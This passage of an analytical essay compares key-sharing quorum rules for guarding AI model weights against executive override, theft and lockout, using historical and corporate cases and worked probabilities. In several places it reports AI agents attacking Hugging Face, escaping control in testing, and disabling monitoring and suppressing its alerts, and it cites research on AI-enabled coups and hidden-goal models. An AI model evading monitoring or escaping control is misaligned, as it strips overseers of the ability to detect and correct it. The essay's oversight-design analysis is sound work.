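Justice Department regulations protected Cox from removal except for "extraordinary improprieties". Bork dismissed him and revoked the regulations three days later. In November a federal judge, Gerhard Gesell, ruled the dismissal illegal because the regulations were still in force when it happened, though an appeals court later vacated the ruling. If Bork had revoked the regulations first, that objection would have been much weaker. A company policy that protects key holders has the same weakness if the person who wants to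 dismiss them can change the policy first.

The refusals did make the override public within hours. After the outcry, the administration appointed a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, with an assurance that Nixon would not remove him unless congressional leaders agreed. Jaworski won his Supreme Court case for the recordings in July 1974, and Nixon resigned two weeks later.

A dispute at the US Treasury in January 2025 is a closer parallel because it concerned access to a system. David Lebryk, the senior career official responsible for the government's payment systems, resisted requests for access from associates of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. The Treasury put him on leave, and he announced his retirement on 31 January. The new Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, approved access that the Treasury described as read-only. In a sworn declaration in February, Joseph Gioeli,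 an official at the bureau that runs the systems, told a federal court that one new employee had mistakenly been given permission to change data in one of them for a brief period. An initial review found no unauthorised changes.

Bessent ran the department, so this was a dispute about the legal limits of his authority rather than a clear breach of an approval rule. A judge temporarily blocked the access on 8 February. Another judge extended the block two weeks later, then relaxed it for staff who had completed training. The courts did act as a check on an executive whose department had removed a reluctant official, but their first order came eight days after Lebryk announced his retirement, and an insider could copy a model in far less time.

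### A check on who gave the order

A system can have many two-person checks and still leave the decision to one person, as American nuclear forces do. According to the Congressional Research Service, a president who orders the use of nuclear weapons proves his identity with a code from a card he carries. Officers verify the code and transmit the order, and each missile crew compares the message with codes from its safe before turning its keys. These checks establish that the order is genuine, but nobody carrying them out is responsible for deciding whether it is wise.

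Officers may refuse an illegal order, but what happens next is unclear. In 2017 Robert Kehler, a former commander of American nuclear forces, told a Senate committee that he would have raised any legal doubts before proceeding. When a senator asked what would happen then, Kehler said he didn't know. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could be sure that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him.

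The main argument for this arrangement is that a president may have only minutes to respond to an attack. An AI company that wants to open a stored model has more time, but its quorum will work the same way if the holders think their job is only to confirm that the request came from the chief executive. The company could check whether they think this by asking each holder to describe a genuine request from the chief executive that the holder would refuse.

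### Breach, amendment and dispute at AI companies

Ignoring a rule, amending it lawfully and disagreeing about what it requires can all look like an override, as in several episodes at AI companies. A split key affects each of these differently.

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful new models before release. In June 2024 The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed that a small test had included an early version of the model and that the board had approved the test only afterwards. By that account Microsoft breached the rule, and a key share held by the board would have prevented the breach only if Microsoft had needed the share to run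 the model.

Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal published two further accounts in 2025, both about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In the first, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the records and found an approval for only one. In the second, Altman told a senior colleague, Mira Murati, that the legal department considered a safety-board review of GPT-4 Turbo unnecessary. When she checked, the company's top lawyer didn't know where Altman had got that impression. If Hagey is right, the first case involved a false report of an approval and the second a dispute about whether a review was required.

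In 2024, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, replied to similar criticism from Toner. He cited a review in which an outside law firm concluded that concerns about product safety or security were not the reason the previous board removed Altman.

A split key would have helped more in these two cases than in the Indian one. A mistaken claim that somebody has approved a request can persuade a colleague to allow it, but it can't supply a missing share of the key. If the safety board had held an essential share, Murati would have had to ask the board for it.

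Altman's removal tested the board's formal authority. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman had described a nonprofit board with a majority of independent directors, who held no equity and had a legal duty to the company's mission. That November the board dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, with a largely new board (CNN, *OpenAI says its board has final say on safety*, 2023).

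The directors broke no rule, because they clearly had the power they used. The law firm's review later found that they had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The employees, who had no vote, made the decision unworkable because the company couldn't operate without them. Exclusive control of a key might not have helped the directors either, since Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that week that his company had the rights and the ability to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. A month later, CNN reports, OpenAI published a framework that gave the board the right to reverse its leadership's decisions about releases, but that right is of limited use if directors are forced out for using it.

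In November 2026, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accused OpenAI of failing to comply with its own internal policies before its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports a company spokesman's reply that the state was singling out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the reports and safeguards OpenAI had produced since July. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

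In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to its models' abilities. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers pause, those with the weakest protections set the pace. OpenAI's 2025 framework likewise lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

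Under Anthropic's previous policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. A change made this way is a lawful amendment, even if it removes the promise that outsiders valued most. A split key can't prevent it, because nobody needs the weights to edit a policy. But if Anthropic had given people key shares to enforce the old promise, they would still have held those shares after the amendment. They could have kept refusing requests that the new policy allowed, though it isn't obvious that they would have been right to do so.

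### The case for security against the company's own leaders

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, makes the most direct argument for restraining executives. It argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, and that leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are among the most likely to try. It therefore recommends security that is "robust against senior executives", to prevent unauthorised access to models without guardrails and to stop anyone from secretly training a model to be loyal to them.

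The argument is that even a dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse, but that a leader no longer needs it if AI systems do their jobs. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system trained to follow any legal instruction. Some staff ask for ethical limits as well, but management persuades the company that these would reduce productivity. The system later carries out instructions that an engineer might have refused.

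If a chief executive asks an engineer to alter the program that supplies a quorum's key, the engineer may object or tell a director. An AI agent with the same permissions might simply make the change. AI systems can also weaken controls without an executive's instruction. The Associated Press reports that, according to California's lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

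*AI-Enabled Coups* acknowledges that its coup scenarios assume AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes. It gives three reasons the safeguards could still help: a leader acting alone can't remove some of them, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service; well-designed safeguards are harder to argue against; and leaders who never see a clear opportunity may never consider seizing power. The third is a reason to set up a quorum early, before a model is valuable enough for anyone to fight over its key. A chief executive who doesn't know which rival or successor might one day hold her job also has a reason to accept limits on it.

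Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, relies more on organisation than on locks. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, address internal deployment, in which a company makes a model available only to itself. They worry that models with hidden aims could escape control and that companies could accumulate power unnoticed. Their main proposals are:

- rules on who may use the most advanced models and for what, with levels of access that depend on need and possibly on security clearance;
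- an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team, which would supervise decisions and enforce the rules through technical monitoring and human review;
- disclosure of a model's abilities and safeguards to cleared employees and relevant government agencies before internal deployment;
- emergency plans drawn up with governments.

Unlike a quorum over a stored file, these proposals cover daily use of a model. An executive who overruled the oversight board would also have to keep more people quiet, especially if a government agency already had the safety documents. But Stix and colleagues address their recommendations to companies, whose leaders can usually abolish an oversight board they created. A quorum could help with this problem, for example if the board held an essential share of the key to every model not yet approved for internal use.

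### To whom does a safety veto answer?

The opposing case begins with executives' accountability. A board can dismiss a chief executive, shareholders can sue, and states can prosecute. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, lists 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained before they let OpenAI restructure. The most important, in the group's view, is the directors' duty to consider only OpenAI's mission (ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity) when deciding safety and security matters. A safety officer whose key share nobody can revoke may have no comparable duty and no superior who can correct him.

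He may also be wrong. He could refuse to release a backup when a service fails, or hold out for a policy that the board has rejected. If a court ordered the company to produce a model for inspection, the executives would face the penalties for disobedience, as Anthropic's executives would have after the Commerce Department's letter, but the company could not comply without him. People who worry about concentrated power have particular reason to dislike this arrangement, because it concentrates some power in him.

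The objection is weaker against a power to refuse than against a power to act. A refusal usually causes delay and expense, but the company can keep using copies that are already running, whereas a release is irreversible. This difference justifies letting someone refuse, but it doesn't require the refusal to be final. Britain's House of Lords, for example, can delay most bills by about a year but cannot stop them. Ministers who insist have to bring the bill back and defend it again.

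A split key can provide a right of appeal. Suppose that the company has one safety officer S, four executives, and three independent directors D₁ to D₃, who are not executives. The dealer gives the first part of the key to the safety officer and also shares that part among the directors so that any two can recover it:

(S ∨ T₂(D₁, D₂, D₃)) ∧ T₂(E₁, E₂, E₃, E₄).

The safety officer and any two of the four executives can approve an ordinary request, which gives six minimal authorised sets. If the safety officer refuses, two executives can still approve it with two of the three directors, which adds 3 × 6 = 18 sets. The chief executive therefore can't override the safety officer alone, nor can the safety officer block a request alone. Permanently blocking a request takes either the safety officer and two directors, or three executives.

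The directors could use this route without telling him, so the key should be in a device that notifies him when they do. The directors also have to be independent in practice, because those who expect to lose their seats for disagreeing with the chief executive will probably approve.

### Making an override difficult and visible

A company can require the old quorum to consent to any change in the rule. For an existing key, this consent is already mathematically necessary. Yvo Desmedt and Sushil Jajodia showed in 1997 how an authorised set of holders can pass a secret to new holders under a new access structure without reconstructing the secret. Because any authorised set can do this, an amendment never needs more people than a release if the key is protected by shares alone. In the company with two officers and four executives, one officer and two executives could create new shares for themselves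 and exclude the other three holders. If the company wants amendments to need more approvals than releases, it has to keep the key in hardware that enforces the higher number.

New models are a larger gap, but public-key encryption can help close it. Anyone can encrypt a file with a public key, but only the matching private key can decrypt it. If each holder has a share of the private key, the training software can encrypt every new checkpoint without asking them, so the existing quorum rule automatically covers each new model. An executive who wants to keep a model outside the quorum must then get somebody to change the software, which leaves a record if the company tracks its code properly. Encrypting checkpoints doesn't protect the unencrypted weights in the training cluster, so the company would still have to control who can log in there.

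Notifying the board is easier to arrange. Toner said in 2024 that OpenAI's directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A system could report every rule change, dismissal of a holder and use of an emergency route directly to independent directors, so that they wouldn't rely on the chief executive for the news. Notice alone doesn't stop anything, but combined with a delay of a few days, it gives directors a chance to intervene before the key is released.

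Protection from dismissal matters because most holders will give in before they are dismissed. Jaworski's terms are a useful model because the president could not remove him without the agreement of people outside the president's control. A company could let only its independent directors dismiss a security officer who holds a share, and require them to give written reasons. They could still dismiss the officer for incompetence or misconduct.

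Employees who advise or inform the approvers may need similar protection. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, saying all three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, approvers have less basis for refusing a request if worried engineers can't speak to them.

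The chief executive can't dismiss outside holders, but if the company chooses and pays them, the executive can replace a difficult one without a public quarrel by letting the contract expire. Outside holders therefore need fixed terms and successors whom the company doesn't choose.

### Evaluators who can report but not refuse

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

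Under the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agrees to four layers of control. It monitors its models, empowers an internal team to make sure the controls work, and engages an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. The text gives the auditor no power to stop a training run or a release, or to refuse access to weights. The committee comes closest to having that power, but the company decides how the committee ensures a fix. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories share no government-appointed auditor or single testing method.

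Anthropic has given evaluators the most access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need approval to publish.

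METR has already used its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the date it examined. This public criticism is useful, but it came far too late to affect what Anthropic did with the models in July.

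OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that their work supports its commitments under the accord. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

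- Apollo has a team of six for four months. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope.
- Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
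- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

As thezvi points out, none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That is the check most likely to detect an executive override.

Critics consider these terms a retreat from Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can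 ask to speak to staff who aren't on its approved list. One real protection in Apollo's terms is that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Under the terms published so far at either company, an evaluator can withhold consent only to its own conclusions. METR said in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had never intended to claim that it audited companies or provided "meaningful oversight or accountability".

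A company could give an evaluator an essential key share, but the science of evaluation may not yet be reliable enough to justify that much power. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research warns that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test. Evaluators also have little time. Mother Jones reports that the outside team investigating the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and delegated much of its analysis to AI agents, which the team considered much less reliable than human researchers. An evaluator who approves releases also becomes partly responsible for them, and may be less willing to criticise them later.

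Commercial ties are also a problem. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, which also funds the evaluation directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. One that does would be a poor choice to hold a veto.

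Financial auditing suggests a more limited power. An auditor can refuse to give a company's accounts a clean opinion, though it doesn't hold the key to the company's safe. The refusal matters because regulators, lenders and investors want to see a clean opinion. A board committee could similarly require an evaluator's signed opinion on a frontier model's safeguards before the model leaves restricted storage, and the committee's directors could hold the key shares that enforce this rule. If the evaluator withheld its opinion, the directors would have to justify any decision to proceed without it. The executives who signed the accord conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If a law required the opinion, the company's leaders could no longer remove the requirement by amending their own policy.

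## Which approval rule holds up best when the threats are compared?

Requiring an outside holder protects the key against executive override, but can also lock the company out of its own model. Measures against collusion similarly hinder honest requesters, who must obtain every approval that thieves would need. The example of an invented company illustrates how large these drawbacks are. The comparison of the company's rules and the later matching of rules to acts are original analysis, not published findings.

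### Five rules for one company

The company has two security officers, four executives and five safety staff. One of the executives is the chief executive, and the other ten people all work under her. The company could also give a key share to someone outside. It is choosing among five rules for releasing the key to a model's weights:

- **Rule A:** any three of the six officers and executives.
- **Rule B:** one officer and two executives, as in the earlier examples.
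- **Rule C:** rule B plus one member of the safety staff.
- **Rule D:** rule B plus two members of the safety staff.
- **Rule E:** rule D plus the outside holder.

| Rule | Smallest authorised set | Can executives alone approve? | Can the chief executive and her staff approve? | Smallest blocking set | Chance that enough holders are reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Yes | Yes | 4 | 0.999 |
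| B | 3 | No | Yes | 2 (both officers) | 0.986 |
| C | 4 | No | Yes | 2 (both officers) | 0.986 |
| D | 5 | No | Yes | 2 (both officers) | 0.986 |
| E | 6 | No | No | 1 (the outside holder) | 0.887 |

Rule A is the hardest to block. Rule B needs no more people and stops the executives from acting alone.

Rules C and D bring in people who may understand the model's dangers better. By the earlier calculation for five independent reviewers, a bad request gets past the safety staff 41% of the time under rule C and 8% under rule D.

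Rules A to D do not stop a chief executive who is willing to pressure her staff. Suppose there is a 1% chance that she pressures all of them and they all give in. The risk of a forced release is then at least 1% under all four rules, even though rule D requires five people and rule A only three. Under rule E she also needs the outsider. If there is a 2% chance that the outsider would go along with her, the risk from this cause falls to 0.02%. The extra safety staff in rule D help against a thief or a badly judged request, but much less against pressure from their own boss.

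### When holders can't be reached

The last column of the table assumes that each holder is reachable 90% of the time, independently of the others. For rule A, approval is impossible only if at most two of the six are reachable, which has probability

0.1⁶ + 6 × 0.9 × 0.1⁵ + 15 × 0.9² × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.0013.

For the other rules, the company can work out the chance for each group of holders and multiply:

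- at least one of two officers: 1 − 0.1² = 0.99
- at least two of four executives: 1 − 0.1⁴ − 4 × 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.9963
- at least one of five safety staff: 1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999
- at least two of five safety staff: 1 − 0.1⁵ − 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.99954
- the outside holder: 0.9

Rule B therefore gives 0.99 × 0.9963 = 0.986. Multiplying this by 0.99999 for rule C, or by 0.99954 for rule D, still gives 0.986 after rounding. Rule E multiplies rule D's result by 0.9, giving 0.887.

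Moving from rule C to rule D delays fewer than one extra request in 2,000, a small drawback given the better protection against a requester who shops around for approval. Most delays under rules B, C and D happen because both officers are away. A third officer would raise the figure for rule D to 0.995, but would also give a requester one more officer to try.

The outside seat causes most of the delay under rule E, and the company can fill it in several ways. In this table, each outsider has the same 2% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others:

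| Outside approval required | Chance that the whole rule can be met | Chance that enough outsiders are corrupt | Outsiders who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named holder | 0.887 | 2% | 1 |
| Either of two | 0.976 | 4% | 2 |
| Both of two | 0.799 | 0.04% | 1 |
| Any two of three | 0.958 | 0.12% | 2 |

Accepting either of two outsiders recovers about 90% of what the company lost by adding the first one. But anyone who wants to bribe, threaten or fool an outsider can pick the easier target, so the chance that a corrupt one is available nearly doubles. Requiring approval from two of three outsiders looks like the best compromise. It is slightly less convenient than accepting either of two, but a thief needs two accomplices outside the company, and no single outsider can hold up a release. The advantage shrinks if one employer or government can put pressure on all three.

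### The election that nobody could count

Losing a required share is worse than being unable to reach its holder for a day, because the loss is permanent. *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* (Turner, 2025) describes such a loss at the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body whose members include many of the people who design such schemes. From 17 October to 16 November 2025, members voted for three directors and four officers using Helios, an open-source system that encrypts the votes. Three members of the election committee acted as trustees, each with part of the decryption key, and the system needed all three parts. The other two trustees uploaded their parts, but nobody could decrypt the result because the third had irretrievably lost his.

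The association had required all three trustees to decrypt the result so that "no two trustees could collude" to learn the outcome or see how individuals had voted, according to its announcement, which is reposted in Gutmann's (2025) mailing list message, *When your security is too secure*. After the failure, the association voided the election and reran it from 21 November to 20 December with the same voters and candidates. It also changed the rule so that any two of the three could decrypt the result, and promised clearer written procedures for trustees.

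heise online's *WTF* describes the new rule as a slight weakening of security. How slight depends on how one counts. If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a key, requiring all three leads to a lockout 3% of the time, compared with 0.03% for two out of three. If each also has a 2% chance of being corrupt, the chance of enough corrupt trustees rises from 0.0008% to 0.12%. The change therefore makes a lockout about 100 times less likely and successful collusion about 150 times more likely. Collusion is still improbable if the trustees are independent, so the association probably made the right choice.

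With the same 1% chance of loss, the invented company would lock itself out permanently about 0.01% of the time under rule D and 1% under rule E. Requiring any two of three outsiders, instead of a single one, would cut the rule E figure to 0.04%. The association's lockout lost it about a month because its members could vote again, whereas a company that had kept only one encrypted copy of a withdrawn model would have to train it again.

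Spare copies of a key help only if they don't all fail together. On 8 March 2026, officials in the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt could not open an electronic ballot box containing 2,048 votes. Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) quotes a government spokesman as saying that staff tried three USB sticks, all with the correct code, and none worked. SRF's *E-Voting-Panne* reports that the canton suspended electronic voting until the end of the year and that prosecutors opened an investigation into suspected electoral fraud. Nobody had yet established the cause, though one security expert suggested that staff might have overlooked an expiry date on the keys. If so, a fourth stick made the same way would probably have failed too.

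A company can look for such faults by having the holders decrypt a harmless test file every few months. If the rule needs every holder, a test can reveal a missing share sooner but can't help the company recover from the loss. With a spare holder, the company can notice that a share is missing and replace it before another is lost.

### How delay loosens a rule

Fear of a lockout can lead an organisation to weaken a quorum without changing the rule on paper. In *REACTIVE*, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira examined how real elections use trustees. They argue that if a volunteer trustee loses a key, people are likely to blame the organisers and the technology supplier more than the volunteer. Both therefore have a strong incentive to arrange the key generation so that they get copies of all the keys, even if only to recover from a mistake.

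In one Belgian university election, the trustees backed up their keys on USB sticks but kept control of the copies. In 2022, officials in Franklin County, Idaho, used a threshold scheme, which can already tolerate a missing trustee. They still put the trustees' devices, along with thumb drives containing exported copies of the keys, in safes controlled by the election administrator. The trustees were ordinary citizens using equipment and software that someone else had given them, and Benaloh and colleagues conclude that their real impact seems minimal.

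Benaloh and colleagues also describe a way to add spares to a system that needs every key. Three trustees sitting around a table each give a copy of their key to the person on the left. Any two of them then hold all three keys, so the rule has become two out of three, although the software still asks for three keys. The trustees can do this openly as a precaution. But a security officer at an AI company who expected to be away could also give an executive a copy of his share, and no one could tell from the shares that the officers no longer had a veto.

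Some users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, have loosened approval rules to save time. The tool normally asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that users therefore can't start a large task and walk away, and that some developers choose to bypass the checks. They use a setting that turns off every permission prompt, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls unsafe in most situations. These developers weren't key holders guarding a model and were free to change the setting, but an executive who can order an administrator to install a workaround has much the same freedom.

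### Approvals that become a habit

Even when people keep a strict approval rule, they may stop reading what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the commands are probably safe.

Tests with dangerous commands are more informative. In an account of Anthropic's data, Hyrax reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If each of the five approvers under rule D independently had a 5% chance of catching a bad request, together they would catch it 23% of the time, only a little more often than one tester early in a session.

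Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting a task, compared with 3% of individual prompts. People may read plans more carefully because they come up less often and matter more. They may also reject a safe plan because they want the program built differently, which would make the gap overstate the difference in scrutiny. Anthropic also had an interest in the comparison, since it was promoting a mode in which an AI system makes most of these decisions.

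Hospitals offer a closer parallel because many require two nurses to check high-risk drugs. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, reports that adherence is often inconsistent. The barriers include interruptions, heavy workloads, a belief that the risk is low, and having no second nurse available. A record that two nurses checked a drug doesn't show that each checked it independently. In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants carried out a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check.

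The benefits of a second check also look modest. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study in which double-checking was associated with 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses, 29% lower than the 2.98 for single checks. If the second nurse had independently caught nine out of ten of the errors that the first missed, the rate would have been 90% lower.

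The evidence does not rule out better results when the second check is independent. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the comparative studies in that review did not define independent double-checking or investigate whether staff followed it. Hospitals evidently can't get two independent judgments just by asking for two signatures, and a company that adds approvers without giving them time to check has little reason to expect better results.

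### Matching the rule to the act

No single rule suits everything a company does with its weights. If the company used rule B throughout, three insiders could export a model. Rule D would still let the chief executive push an export through, and it would overload the holders with routine requests. If researchers made 40 requests a day, each officer and each executive would have to review about 20 of them, which would take more than three hours at ten minutes each. Under rule E, an unreachable holder would also delay four or five of the 40 requests every day, which would soon create pressure to keep a spare copy of the key.

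The company can instead choose a rule for each act according to how often it happens and whether a mistake is reversible:

| Act | Frequency | Can the company undo it? | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine research access | Many times a day | Largely, if the researcher never receives readable weights | One colleague from another team, through approval software |
| Restoring a withdrawn model | Rarely | Usually, by shutting the model down again | Rule D, with a waiting period and notice to independent directors |
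| Exporting weights | A few times a year | No | Rule D plus two of three outside holders |
| Changing the rule | Rarely | Perhaps not, if the new holders object | At least as strict as exporting, with a longer wait |

For research access, the key holders should approve the program researchers use to run the model and the kinds of work they may do with it. Software can then handle individual requests, each with a stated reason, a time limit and a log entry. This gives the holders a few large decisions to examine carefully instead of thousands of small ones. But the program must not let a researcher copy the weights, because one colleague's approval would then be enough to export them.

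When the company wants to restore a withdrawn model, the main question is whether the original problem still exists. The safety staff are likely to know most about that, and they usually have days or weeks to investigate. Rule D guarantees them two of the five approvals. It doesn't protect them from the chief executive, but the waiting period gives the directors time to object, and the company can switch the model off again if the directors turn out to be right. If the company withdrew the model because it had broken out of its test environment, shutting it down again might not undo the harm, so the rule for exporting weights would be safer.

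Exporting weights justifies the most inconvenience because it is irreversible. A rule that requires approval from two of three outside holders can be met 95.8% of the time, so a company that exported weights four times a year would face a delay about once every six years. The same rule would delay one or two of the 40 research requests made each day. Moving an encrypted backup between two of the company's own sites doesn't require the key, so it needn't go through this procedure. The outside holders' power to refuse still raises the earlier question of whom they answer to. A right of appeal to independent directors could limit that power.

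Changing the rule has to be at least as hard as the most closely guarded act. If rule B were enough for an amendment, one officer and two executives could vote to apply rule B to exports and then export the model. Key shares alone can't make an amendment harder than a release or limit an approval to one kind of request, so the company needs hardware that applies a different rule to each kind.

If amendments are too difficult, though, the company can't replace holders who leave or lose their shares. It should agree on replacements in advance, because people locked out of something valuable are poorly placed to judge how far to relax a rule and may choose whoever is at hand. Turner reports that Michel Abdalla replaced the trustee who had lost his key, and IACR (2025) lists Abdalla as the association's president at the time. He may have been an excellent choice for an election among cryptographers.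 But an AI company that gave a departed safety reviewer's share to an executive would have changed rule D, even with the same number of shares and the same threshold.
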